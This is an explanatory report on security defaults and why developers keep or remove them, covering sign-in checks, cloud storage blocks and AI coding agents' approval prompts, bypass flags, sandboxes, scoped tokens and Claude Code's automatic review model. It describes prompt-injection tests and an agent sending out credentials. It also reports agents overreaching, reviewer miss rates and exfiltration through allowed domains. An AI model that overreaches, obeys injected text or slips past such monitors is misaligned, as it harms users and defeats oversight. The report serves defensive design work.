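Forcing a team to choose a limit makes it consider the question, but a team with two days left may type "none" just to get the tool running. A rule that nobody can turn off avoids this, and it suits limits that have no legitimate exceptions, such as capping a refund at what the customer paid. A fixed $100 refund limit, however, would make the tool useless to a shop that sells $900 ovens.

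A setting is optional only for the people who can change it. If the shop's owner can change the limit but the four developers can't, the developers have to work within it.

### Why people keep defaults

Changing a setting takes effort, because a developer has to find it, work out what it does and test the result. People also tend to read a default as a recommendation, and to judge the alternatives against what they already have. Removing a protection also makes someone responsible for the decision. If a developer deletes a $100 limit and a stranger takes $1,000, her manager will ask her why she deleted it, whereas she would have much less to explain if the tool had never had a limit. This responsibility only discourages her if people can find out who made the change.

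All of these reasons can keep an insecure default in place too.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that each compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. Selecting an option in advance raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. If 40% of teams would add a refund limit themselves, an effect of that size would lead about 67% to keep one that was already there.

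A vendor can't count on a 27-point effect, though. Defaults had a positive, statistically significant effect in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and made people less likely to choose the preselected option in two. Chance accounted for only about 2% of this variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices.

Defaults also worked better when the design made them look like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference, which seems to contradict the first reason for keeping a default. But Jachimowicz and colleagues relied on two people's ratings of each study's design, and that effort hardly varied across the studies. None of them included a difference like the one in Chile, where people could once decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later needed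 a notarised statement.

Time pressure may strengthen the effect of defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments in which preselecting the desired option helped more when people had little time to decide. The advantage was trivial or absent when they had longer. If developers behave similarly, a team rushing to set up its refund tool is especially likely to accept the limit it comes with. But once that limit starts to delay the team's work, time pressure becomes a reason to remove it.

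### Sign-in checks at Google and Microsoft

Two-step verification requires a password and a second proof of identity. Google began enrolling users automatically in 2021. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that the company had enrolled more than 150 million people and required it for over 2 million YouTube creators. Account compromises fell by 50% "among those users".

9to5Google (2022) quoted Google as comparing these users with people who were "not enrolled", rather than with the same users before enrolment. If so, part of the difference may come from which accounts Google enrolled. The figure also combines automatic enrolment with a requirement, and Kim doesn't report how many people turned the check off. The result is encouraging for consumers, who each protect their own account, but it is weak evidence about developers with a product to release.

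In 2013 Microsoft began requiring a second proof of identity for consumer accounts, blocking sign-ins after 60 days if the user had not added one. Some of its teams feared that users would hate the requirement, but according to Microsoft (2023), account hacking fell by more than 80% and customer retention improved by more than 5%.

Microsoft could not impose multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, on business customers because each customer's administrators controlled its accounts. It first promoted the feature, then stopped charging for it. In October 2019 it introduced "security defaults", which turn on multifactor authentication for each new tenant (one organisation's set of accounts). In 2022 it began extending the defaults to existing tenants.

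| Stage | Share of users with multifactor authentication |
|---|---|
| 2017, after promotional campaigns | 0.7% |
| A year after it became free in 2018 | 1.8% |
| After it became the default for new tenants | More than 25% |
| November 2023, with the default extended to older tenants | Just over 37% |

Dropping the price raised use by 1.1 percentage points, so the fee was not the main obstacle. The larger increases coincided with the defaults, but the pandemic also changed how people worked, and Microsoft says both helped raise use to 25%. It also attributes more than half of all use in 2023 to security defaults, which would be at least 18 of the 37 percentage points.

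More than 80% of new tenants kept Microsoft's defaults, as did more than 94% of the existing tenants that received them. The second figure is partly due to how Microsoft chose those tenants. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, explains that Microsoft started with organisations that had never changed their security settings and weren't using older sign-in methods that the defaults would block. Their administrators could postpone the change for 14 days or opt out, but administrators who had never changed a security setting were unlikely to opt out.

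Microsoft also reports 80% fewer compromises in tenants with the defaults, but this figure too compares different groups of customers. Weinert compared tenants that have the defaults with all tenants, while the 2023 figure compares them with tenants that lack the defaults. Neither comparison follows the same organisations before and after they got the defaults.

These administrators are more like developers than Google's users are, because they decide for other people and deal with the complaints. But they rarely have to choose between the sign-in check and shipping a product.

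### Public storage on AWS

The closest comparison for developers is Amazon S3, the AWS storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, but a developer can make one public by mistake. In 2018 AWS added a block that overrides such mistakes, and since April 2023 it has applied the block to every new bucket. AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that buckets created on the AWS website already had the block by default. The change extended it to buckets created with code, templates and command-line tools.

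A developer who now tries to make a new bucket public gets an "Access Denied" error. To go further, she has to delete the block on public access, which requires a separate permission. Her company can withhold that permission, and *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) recommends restricting it across the whole organisation.

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring cloud systems, tracks the block among its customers. Its 2023 *State of Cloud Security* reports that coverage rose from 52% of buckets in October 2022 to 72% a year later. The new default can't easily explain the whole rise. If older buckets had stayed as they were and every new one had the block, new buckets would have had to make up about 42% of the total within a year to produce that increase. Some developers probably added the block to old buckets, and Datadog also attributes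 part of the rise to wider awareness.

By September 2024 the block covered 79% of buckets, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024). Yet the share of buckets that were public hardly changed, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024. Most newly covered buckets would probably have been private anyway, and some of the public ones may be public on purpose, such as those holding images for a website. The block may also have prevented mistakes that would have raised the figure. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the public share fell from 5% to 2.6% over the same year, and Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023. Together, these results suggest that a default can reduce exposure, but that the share of resources with a protection is a poor measure of how much safer they are.

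New defaults also don't protect what developers built earlier. IMDSv2, a stricter way for AWS servers to obtain their credentials, makes those credentials harder to steal. In 2024, 42% of recently launched servers enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. AWS had made it the default only for some servers. Of all servers, 70% had used only IMDSv2 for two weeks, yet only 32% enforced it. At least 38% could therefore have enforced it without breaking anything, so the burden of the safeguard is unlikely to explain why their owners hadn't.

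### What AI products switch on

AI products vary a good deal in what they switch on from the start.

| Product | Initial setting | Who can remove the protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filters | Block hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of medium or high severity | Any customer can change the threshold, but turning a filter off requires Microsoft's approval | Microsoft, 2024 |
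| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Off until a team configures its policies | The team | AWS, undated |
| Claude Code | Asks before running commands or changing files | The developer, with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Anthropic for the default, Docker (September 2026) for the switch |
| Codex CLI | Edits project files without asking, within its own sandbox | The developer, with `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` | Zhong and colleagues and Dhuri (2026) for the default, Docker for the switch |
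| Gemini CLI | Asks before changing files | The developer, with `--yolo` or by pressing Ctrl+Y during a session | Zhong and colleagues for the default, Docker for the switch |

The Azure filters are the closest to a protection that nobody can turn off. In 2024, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, only "managed customers" could apply to turn them off, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. Removing the default filter still needed special approval in May 2026, according to an answer posted on Microsoft's question site. Customers can adjust the severity level for each category themselves, so they can reduce false blocks without asking to remove the whole filter.

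These filters would do little to protect the refund agent, because a polite email asking for somebody else's money contains no hate or violence. Detecting prompt injection is a separate function, and Microsoft's documentation from autumn 2024 was inconsistent about whether it was on by default. One page listed detection of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) as off by default, while Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* included prompt injection by users among the risks that default safety aimed to reduce, so a team should check the setting on its own system.

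Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) is the source for the coding agents' switches. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has an interest in the subject, but the names of the switches are easy to check. *YOLO Mode* does not discuss logging. A developer who types one of these switches when starting an agent leaves no trace of it in the project's files, whereas a customer who asks Microsoft to turn off a filter has at least put the request in writing. A company that wants to know how its coding agents run would need its own record of who removed the prompts, when and on which machine.

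Some AI services have a default setting that makes credentials easier to steal. Azure Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models, creates long-lived keys with each new resource. In September 2026, 97% of Azure organisations had left this default unchanged, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). Among organisations using Amazon Bedrock, 17% used its long-lived keys, and nearly half of those using Gemini used Google's. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Azure figure counts organisations where the keys exist, even if nobody uses them. But it seems unlikely that 97% of Azure organisations would have asked for these keys.

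Vendors have a reason to choose open defaults. A customer whose first request fails with a permission error may try a competitor, while a stolen key mostly harms people other than the vendor. In the 2023 edition of Datadog's study, the security engineer Brad Geesaman similarly argued that insecure initial settings "optimize for the ease of initial adoption" and become hard to tighten once the system works. Microsoft's retention figures suggest that vendors may overestimate how many customers a protective setting would drive away, at least among consumers.

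### When a default lasts

A protective default costs something each time it interrupts work, while removing it costs something once. Let *c* be the cost of one interruption, *n* the number of interruptions a person expects over the period she is thinking about, and *K* the cost of removal, which includes finding the setting, changing it and explaining the change. If she puts no value on the protection itself, she will keep the default as long as

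*c* × *n* < *K*

Suppose a shop's staff must approve each refund above $100, which takes four minutes. The shop has three such refunds a day, so the limit takes 12 minutes of staff time a day. Removing it takes 30 minutes, including a message to the manager. The team would recover that time in two and a half days, so it will probably remove the limit within the week.

The vendor or the manager could set the limit at $250. If that stopped only one refund a week, the shop would spend about 16 minutes a month waiting, and a team looking a month ahead would leave the limit alone. The manager could instead require a written case and two signatures for any change. If that took five hours, removing the limit would take longer than a month of waiting. But the shop would still spend 240 minutes a month waiting, and a frustrated developer might let the agent pay a $180 refund as two refunds of $90.

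The formula also shows why a default lasts when keeping it takes no effort. Over a long enough period, any repeated effort will exceed the one-time effort of turning the default off. The block on public storage takes no effort to keep on a bucket that nobody wants to open, however long it stays there. The sign-in check takes users a few seconds each time, so people who keep it for years must either value the protection or never get round to removing it.

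Claude Code's approval prompts should fail this test quickly. Suppose a session has 40 prompts that take five seconds each, and typing the flag that removes them takes ten seconds. By the third prompt, a developer has spent more time answering prompts than it would have taken to remove them. If effort were all that mattered, hardly anyone would keep them.

Yet even the heavy users in Anthropic's data, who remove the prompts more often than newcomers do, keep at least some of them in most sessions. That is far more than the calculation predicts. Some developers may not know about the flag, and others may have reduced the number of prompts with "always allow" rules. The rest probably see some benefit in the prompts or take the word "dangerously" seriously. In the example, a developer who knowingly keeps all 40 prompts must think they are worth at least 190 seconds of her time.

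The higher rate among heavy users fits the formula for two reasons. They expect more prompts, and they may have come to see less risk in removing them. Anthropic could separate these explanations by comparing developers with similar experience whose tasks produce very different numbers of prompts. If the burden of repeated prompts matters most, developers who get many prompts should remove them more often.

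A deadline affects both sides of the formula. When time is short, each interruption matters more, but so does the half hour needed to find and change a setting. A team in a hurry will therefore probably keep a default that rarely interrupts its work and remove one that often does, especially if a single flag is enough to turn it off.

### A template that opts everyone out

The effort of removing a default protects only those who have to make that effort. When AWS announced its block on public storage, it told teams that needed public buckets to review their "code, scripts, AWS CloudFormation templates, and any other automation". CloudFormation templates are reusable files that describe cloud systems. The advice was sensible for a team with a public website, but an exception written into reusable code can spread. A developer whose bucket holds product photographs might add a step to her script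 that deletes the block. If another developer copied the script six months later to store customers' invoices, it would delete the block on that bucket too.

*K* might have been 30 minutes for the first developer, but it was zero for the second, who may not know that he has removed anything. The open setting is now his default, and the usual reasons people keep defaults discourage him from restoring the block. The script looks like his colleague's recommendation, and changing it would take effort. His new bucket still starts out private, but the block no longer protects it from a later mistake that would make it public.

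Nobody appears to have measured how often people copy an exception this way, but it is plausible given how much they copy agent settings between public repositories. The refund tool has the same weakness if its limit is in a file that other shops can reuse.

An exception is safer if copying the file doesn't copy the exception. The vendor could store the shop's choice of "no limit" in the shop's account, so that another shop using the same template would start again at $100. AWS's separate permission can serve the same purpose. If the second developer's account lacks that permission, his copied script will fail when it tries to delete the block, and he will have to ask someone why the block is there.

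### One switch for too many protections

A default can also bundle so many protections that one unworkable requirement leads an organisation to turn them all off. Microsoft's security defaults work as a package, which requires an organisation to stop using older sign-in methods on every account. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers can't do this for certain accounts and that others need exceptions for automated processes. Suppose an office with 200 employees has one scanner that only supports an older sign-in method. To keep it working, the administrator has to switch off the whole package, including the requirement that employees give a second proof of identity.

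The refund tool could have the same fault if one switch controlled the $100 limit, the check against duplicate refunds and the rule that money goes only to the original card. A team that wanted to pay a $180 refund would have to turn off all three. If each had its own setting, the team could raise the limit and keep the other two.

Switching off a broad default doesn't always make an organisation less secure. Some of the tenants that left security defaults moved to Conditional Access, Microsoft's more detailed system of sign-in rules, and Weinert describes some of them as adding more security. Microsoft tells customers with certain premium licences that security defaults are "probably not right for you". The nearly 20% of new tenants that dropped security defaults therefore include both organisations with better protection and organisations with none, and the published figures don't separate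 them.

In November 2023, Microsoft began adding ready-made Conditional Access policies to eligible tenants. An administrator can exclude a single account from a policy, or turn off one policy and keep the others. For the first 90 days, each policy only logs what it would have done, so the administrator can find devices it would block, such as an old scanner, before they stop working. Microsoft then turns the policy on unless someone has disabled it.

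Separate settings are harder to manage because someone has to understand every exception. Weinert points out that many of Microsoft's customers have no security experts and often no IT staff. For them, a single setting that stays on is probably better than a dozen that nobody reads. The refund team could have both a simple default and separate settings if the vendor turned on all three protections together and let the team change each one individually.

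## Sandboxes, narrow credentials and automatic review in place of prompts

Developers are likely to leave a safeguard on if it takes little effort, so one remedy for bypassed safeguards is to make them less work. The challenge is to interrupt developers less without losing the protection.

A sandbox limits what any command can reach, so harmless commands can run without a permission prompt. Narrow, short-lived credentials make a service reject requests outside the agent's task. With automatic review, a second model checks the agent's requests instead of a person.

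### Limits on files and network access

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox the company added to Claude Code that October. The developer chooses which folders and internet domains shell commands may use, and the operating system enforces the choice. By default, a command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against the developer's list. The same limits apply to every script or program the command starts.

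A sandbox avoids the main weakness of wildcard rules. Even if a developer has allowed every Python command, the operating system still stops the code from deleting a folder outside the sandbox or contacting an unlisted website, so nobody has to work out from a command's text what it will do.

A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. An agent that could contact any website could send out any passwords it could read, and one that could change any file could probably escape the sandbox. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this danger by tricking a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. When Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, the agent sent out cloud credentials 24 times. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the theft.

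Anthropic found that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in its own use, which would reduce 40 prompts in a session to about six. That is a big improvement, but answering six prompts still takes longer than typing the bypass flag, so a developer who cared only about effort would switch the prompts off. The company did not publish the number of sessions or the kind of work, and its engineers could ask the people who built the sandbox for help.

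### Why developers leave the sandbox

The sandbox replaces many small interruptions with setup work, some of which comes at bad moments. Suppose the refund team's developer lets a coding agent work on the refund tool. The agent tries to download a testing library, and Claude Code prompts her to approve the download site, as it does for every new domain. The tests then call the payment company's practice service, which triggers another prompt. Next, they fail to connect to a database they need, because it runs on her computer outside the sandbox.

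The sandbox can also fail to start. Anthropic has a troubleshooting entry for developers who run it inside a container and see only "Operation not permitted". A developer who gets that message near a deadline could spend an hour finding the cause or restart the agent in bypass mode.

Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside, a change that the company says had little effect on security. Customers' security teams also found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

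Some risk remains even when the sandbox works. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Anthropic recommends that developers who want to restrict those too run the whole program in a container or virtual machine. Any permitted network connection can also carry data out. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could make Cowork upload a user's files through Anthropic's API, which was on the approved list because Cowork can't function without it. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's token. It also advises treating approval of a domain as permission to use everything that domain offers.

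A sandbox would help even less with the refund agent. The agent needs access to the payment service, so the sandbox would let wrong refunds through along with correct ones.

### One refund, from request to expiry

The agent's credential can be much more specific than a list of domains. In this invented example, a customer logs in to the shop's website at 10:00 and asks for a refund on a $45 kettle, order 4417.

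1. The website asks a token service for a credential. It takes the order number from her account, so nothing she writes to the agent can change it.
2. The token service checks that the order is hers. It issues a token that allows one refund on order 4417, of at most $45, to the original card, within ten minutes.
3. The agent reads her message, looks up the order and requests the refund.
4. A proxy compares the request with the token. It then adds the shop's real payment password, which the agent never holds, and forwards the request to the payment service.
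5. The payment goes through at 10:01, and the token service marks the token as used. If the agent tries again, the proxy refuses.
6. The token expires at 10:10, which would have ended the agent's access even if it had never paid the refund.

In Claude Code's web version, the agent's sandbox contains a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks what the agent is sending, including whether it is going to the right branch, and then adds the real GitHub token. Cowork similarly keeps the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine and gives each session a limited token, which can be revoked without cutting off the user.

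These controls work without prompts, but somebody has to build and maintain the token service and the proxy. A team of four with a Friday deadline probably can't, unless the payment company or another vendor supplies them. Also, if a refund above $100 waits an hour for a manager, a ten-minute token will expire before she approves the refund. The shop should issue the token after her approval, or someone will soon make tokens last a year to avoid the problem.

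### Authorisation instead of approval

Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, argues in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* that services should authorise what an agent does because people tire of approving it. He writes that after a handful of harmless requests he approves the next one almost automatically, so he is in bypass mode but still has to sit at the keyboard.

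Companies give employees accounts and let each service decide what those accounts may do, rather than checking every script an employee runs. Fisher wants the same arrangement for agents, since the services' checks "don't get tired". He imagines one colleague, Alice, who uses bypass mode, and another, Bob, who keeps the prompts. Bob makes him more nervous, because keeping the prompts shows that Bob's computer holds credentials he doesn't trust the agent with, and sooner or later Bob will approve the wrong request.

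Fisher is right that a limit enforced by the service is more reliable than a tired person reading prompts. His claim that bypass mode forces developers to give their agents proper permissions is much weaker, because the flag works just as well on a computer that stores administrator passwords. Alice may have the same credentials as Bob and no prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and it seems unlikely that all those users narrowed their credentials first.

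An authorised action may also be unwanted. If the kettle arrived and the customer is lying, the token still allows the refund. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example in which an agent should raise a rent payment to 1,200, while an attacker wants it to redirect a different payment. Both requests use the same tool, so a permission that names only the tool must allow both or neither. A credential tied to the rent payment would block the attacker's request, but it wouldn't ensure that 1,200 was the right amount.

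Sharma and colleagues also measured how much unnecessary access five defences left open on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. Two of the defences left almost the same amount open, but the task-completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly stricter one. A team that finds one permission system too restrictive therefore has reason to try another before widening access.

### A model that reviews the agent's requests

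Deciding whether the user wants an authorised action takes some understanding of what they asked for. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to make that decision.

Auto mode suspends a developer's broadest permission rules, including those that allow any shell command or any Python code. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. If the broad rules still applied, the commands that could do the most damage would skip the review. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules were very broad.

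File reads and searches go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can check and reverse through version control. A model reviews everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick filter first approves or blocks each request, erring towards blocking. If the filter blocks a request, the model reviews it again with more careful reasoning.

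When the model blocks a request, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the developer. If the agent is running unattended, it stops.

The review uses computing power and adds a few seconds to each request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate test of automatic reviewers, measured a typical delay of about three seconds per command. Fifty commands would take an extra two and a half minutes, but the developer could do something else in that time.

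Auto mode has also replaced the ask-first setting described earlier as the default. Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while sessions started by scripts still began with manual approval.

### False blocks and misses

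Anthropic tested the review on its employees' real tool calls, on real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and on artificial attempts to steal data.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

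The more careful second stage removes most false blocks, but it also lets through more of the actions the filter had rightly blocked. By the same formula as for guardrails, the chance of at least one false block in 50 independent reviewed actions is about 18% with both stages (a 0.4% false-block rate) and nearly 99% with the filter alone (8.5%). A developer would probably not tolerate the filter alone for long. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) cites an argument by Reizinger and Brendel that whether a checker is usable at all depends more on false alarms than on missed cases. Auto mode also makes each false block less disruptive, because the agent usually finds another route without involving the developer.

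The risk of a miss also grows with the number of attempts. If an agent overreaches ten times in a year and the review has a 17% chance of missing each attempt, there is about an 84% chance that at least one gets through.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is also not random, because it contains only overreach that somebody noticed. The company adjusted the filter using the same 52 cases, so the results may look better than they would on new ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) raises the broader problem that vendors' own tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

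### Later tests

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

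Claude Code's 93% acceptance rate could not provide this figure, and the decline over a session is good evidence of approval fatigue. The figure may still underestimate careful developers, because the testers were not working on their own projects, had nothing to lose, and may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them do real damage. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

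Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, developers chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research wrote artificial attacks, and the review missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. Little of that result is due to the review, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even in bypass mode.

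Researchers without a contract from Anthropic have tested auto mode too. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested it with deliberately ambiguous requests. In October, Wu, Chen and colleagues ran it on 682 coding tasks that could easily lead to harm. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks in which harm occurred by only a quarter, from 19.7% with no approval to 14.8%. On another benchmark, it blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of harmless tasks.

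That is far less protection than the 83% or 89% in Anthropic's tests, but the results don't directly contradict each other. Wu, Chen and colleagues used a different company's model as the reviewer and another as the agent, and they ran each task once. They chose tasks where harm is easy to overlook, whereas the paid testers saw clearly dangerous commands. They were also promoting their own tool, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox first, shows a reviewing model what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. When they used Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in review, harm fell to 10.0%. An independent repeat of the comparison with Anthropic's own reviewing model would be useful.

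### Which design suits which developer

Developers who would otherwise use bypass mode benefit from any of these designs. Auto mode is the easiest to adopt, and even its weakest independent result is better than having no review. A sandbox protects them more reliably if their work fits inside it. Commenters on *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, an essay from January 2026, describe running bypass mode inside a container, as Dhuri did, and that may be enough for a self-contained project.

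A developer who reads every request carefully has less to gain from auto mode, and Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for such people. But by Anthropic's own figures, she would have to catch over 83% of overreach to do better than auto mode. Few people know their own rate, and the testers' results suggest that many overestimate it. Her team could measure hers by occasionally slipping a fake dangerous request into her prompts, as the study did. A sandbox suits her better because she still judges requests herself but has six prompts to read instead of 40. She could also read the agent's plan more carefully before it starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts, so people seem to engage when the question is worth their time.

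Narrow credentials matter most for work on production systems. A sandbox can't keep an agent out of a live system it has to reach, and automatic review's 17% miss rate is too high when one mistake could delete customers' records. If an agent tried something harmful once a month, the review would miss about two attempts a year. A credential that can't delete records would stop every attempted deletion. Some work will still need dangerous permissions, and for high-stakes changes Anthropic recommends that developers review the agent's actions themselves.

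### Does cheaper protection lead to riskier delegation?

A developer who feels protected may delegate more work, or more dangerous work, and so lose the benefit of the protection. Suppose that harm grows in proportion to the number of tasks she delegates. If auto mode stops 83% of the harm that bypass mode would allow, she would have to delegate almost six times as many tasks to cancel the benefit. If it stops only a quarter, as in the tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, she would have to delegate only a third more.

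Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That is below both thresholds, though close to the second. The figure is only a rough guide to delegation, since the adopters may already have been more productive and pull requests vary in size.

The agent's wider access is more worrying than the amount of work it does. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Its reasons include better models and safeguards, and its developers get more done. But if each mistake can now do ten times as much damage, a review that stops 83% of mistakes doesn't offset the increase.

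*--dangerously-skip-permissions* recommends first setting hard limits on the damage an agent can do, then getting as much as possible out of it within those limits. It warns that people keep the same habits as models become more capable, and so accept risks they never considered. Sandboxes and narrow credentials provide such limits, as long as nobody widens them, whereas automatic review only makes harmful actions less frequent. A team that turns on auto mode should therefore not give the agent more access.

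## Release gates, recorded exceptions and responsibility

Developers facing a release deadline are the most tempted to loosen a sandbox or broaden a credential's permissions. A release gate takes that decision away from them. ITPro's *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* describes a gate as a checkpoint that holds back potentially flawed code until it meets set criteria.

### How a gate works

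Most software teams release through a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that turns a developer's change into a running program. At the shop, it might work like this:

1. A developer submits a change to the agent's code, instructions or settings.
2. The pipeline builds a test copy of the agent and runs the checks on it.
3. Each check reports a pass or a failure.
4. If every check passes, the pipeline logs in to the live server and installs the new version. Otherwise it stops and shows the developer which check failed.

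The fourth step protects the shop only if the developers have no other way to reach the live server. A developer with the administrator's password could install the new version by hand in five minutes.

| Safeguard | What a pipeline can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | The agent sends each email to the guardrail, and blocking is on | The guardrail will catch a new kind of attack |
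| Scoped permissions | The settings contain no wildcard rules, and the agent's account can't delete orders | The task needs every permission that remains |
| Threat modelling | The team has updated its list of threats since it last added a tool | Anyone thought hard about the list |

A check that only looks for the guardrail's name in the code would still pass after the team had raised the threshold until the guardrail stopped almost nothing. A better check sends the test copy twenty emails with planted instructions and fails the release if any of them leads to a refund request. But a model's behaviour varies from run to run, so an agent that obeys 5% of such emails has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing all twenty. If the developer can rerun a failed check, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 74%. The pipeline should therefore count the failures from every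 run.

Permission checks are more dependable because they give a clear pass or fail. The pipeline can log in with the agent's account, try to delete a test order, and check whether the database blocks the deletion.

A gate can preserve the decisions that came out of a threat model, but it can't assess the model itself. If the team listed the double refund as a threat, the pipeline can request the same refund twice and fail the release if both go through. That check still works after the person who thought of it has left. The shop needs a person to find threats that nobody listed. The gate could hold any change that adds a tool, widens a permission or removes a guardrail until someone outside the team has approved it. If it held every change, the reviewer would soon approve them without reading them.

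### An exception for the refund agent

On Wednesday the team switched off the email guardrail because it had blocked honest customers. A strict release gate would stop Friday's launch, but the team could request a recorded exception, a file that the pipeline accepts in place of the missing safeguard.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Safeguard omitted | The guardrail that scans incoming emails for planted instructions |
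| Reason | It blocked three honest customers in a demonstration, and the team needs a week of live traffic to test another detector |
| Temporary limits | The agent drafts replies and refunds, and support staff send them. The refund account starts with $5,000, and nobody tops it up. The new detector logs what it would have blocked |
| Owner | Maya Lind, team lead |
| Approved by | The head of customer service, whose budget pays for wrong refunds |
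| Start and expiry | Friday 2 October to 09:00 on Wednesday 14 October |
| On expiry | The agent loses its payment credential and only answers questions about orders |

The temporary limits matter because staff may stop reading the drafts carefully after the first forty. Even then, the shop can't lose more than $5,000 in refunds, though a careless click could still send one customer's address to another.

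The pipeline checks the expiry date only at each release, so it won't check again if the team releases nothing after 2 October. The expiry therefore has to take effect in the live system. The simplest way is to issue a payment credential that stops working at 09:00 on the 14th. The system should warn Lind a few days earlier, since an unexpected expiry can cause an outage.

If the new detector is ready by then, the team turns on blocking, passes the gate and gets a new credential. If it isn't, staff go back to paying refunds by hand, or Lind asks for an extension, for which she would need to give a new reason and show what the detector had logged. A request for a second extension should go to someone more senior, or the head of customer service may end up granting one every fortnight.

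If the team only promises to add the guardrail later and then gets busy, the agent keeps paying refunds without it. Postponing the work then makes sense only if the team is likely enough to come back to it. That likelihood matters much less with an enforced expiry, because the extra risk ends on the 14th either way and a team that hasn't finished has to process refunds manually.

Expiry dates would also help with agents that companies have abandoned. In a survey for Cequence, 31% of AI agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and Cequence says many left working credentials behind.

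### Central control of bypass mode

A pipeline checks only what the team releases, so it doesn't detect when a developer runs a coding agent in bypass mode on her laptop, where the agent may be able to reach the same systems. Several vendors now let a company's administrators block that mode for everyone.

In Claude Code, the setting `disableBypassPermissionsMode` blocks bypass mode, and a similar one blocks auto mode. A developer can put either in her own settings file, but Anthropic recommends central settings, which she can't override. The example file in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* also makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules, so a wildcard rule for Python that someone added in a hurry would have no effect.

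OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. A company that wants to stop bypass mode in Codex has to set a requirement. OpenAI's example blocks both the never-ask setting and full access to the computer, including the `--yolo` switch.

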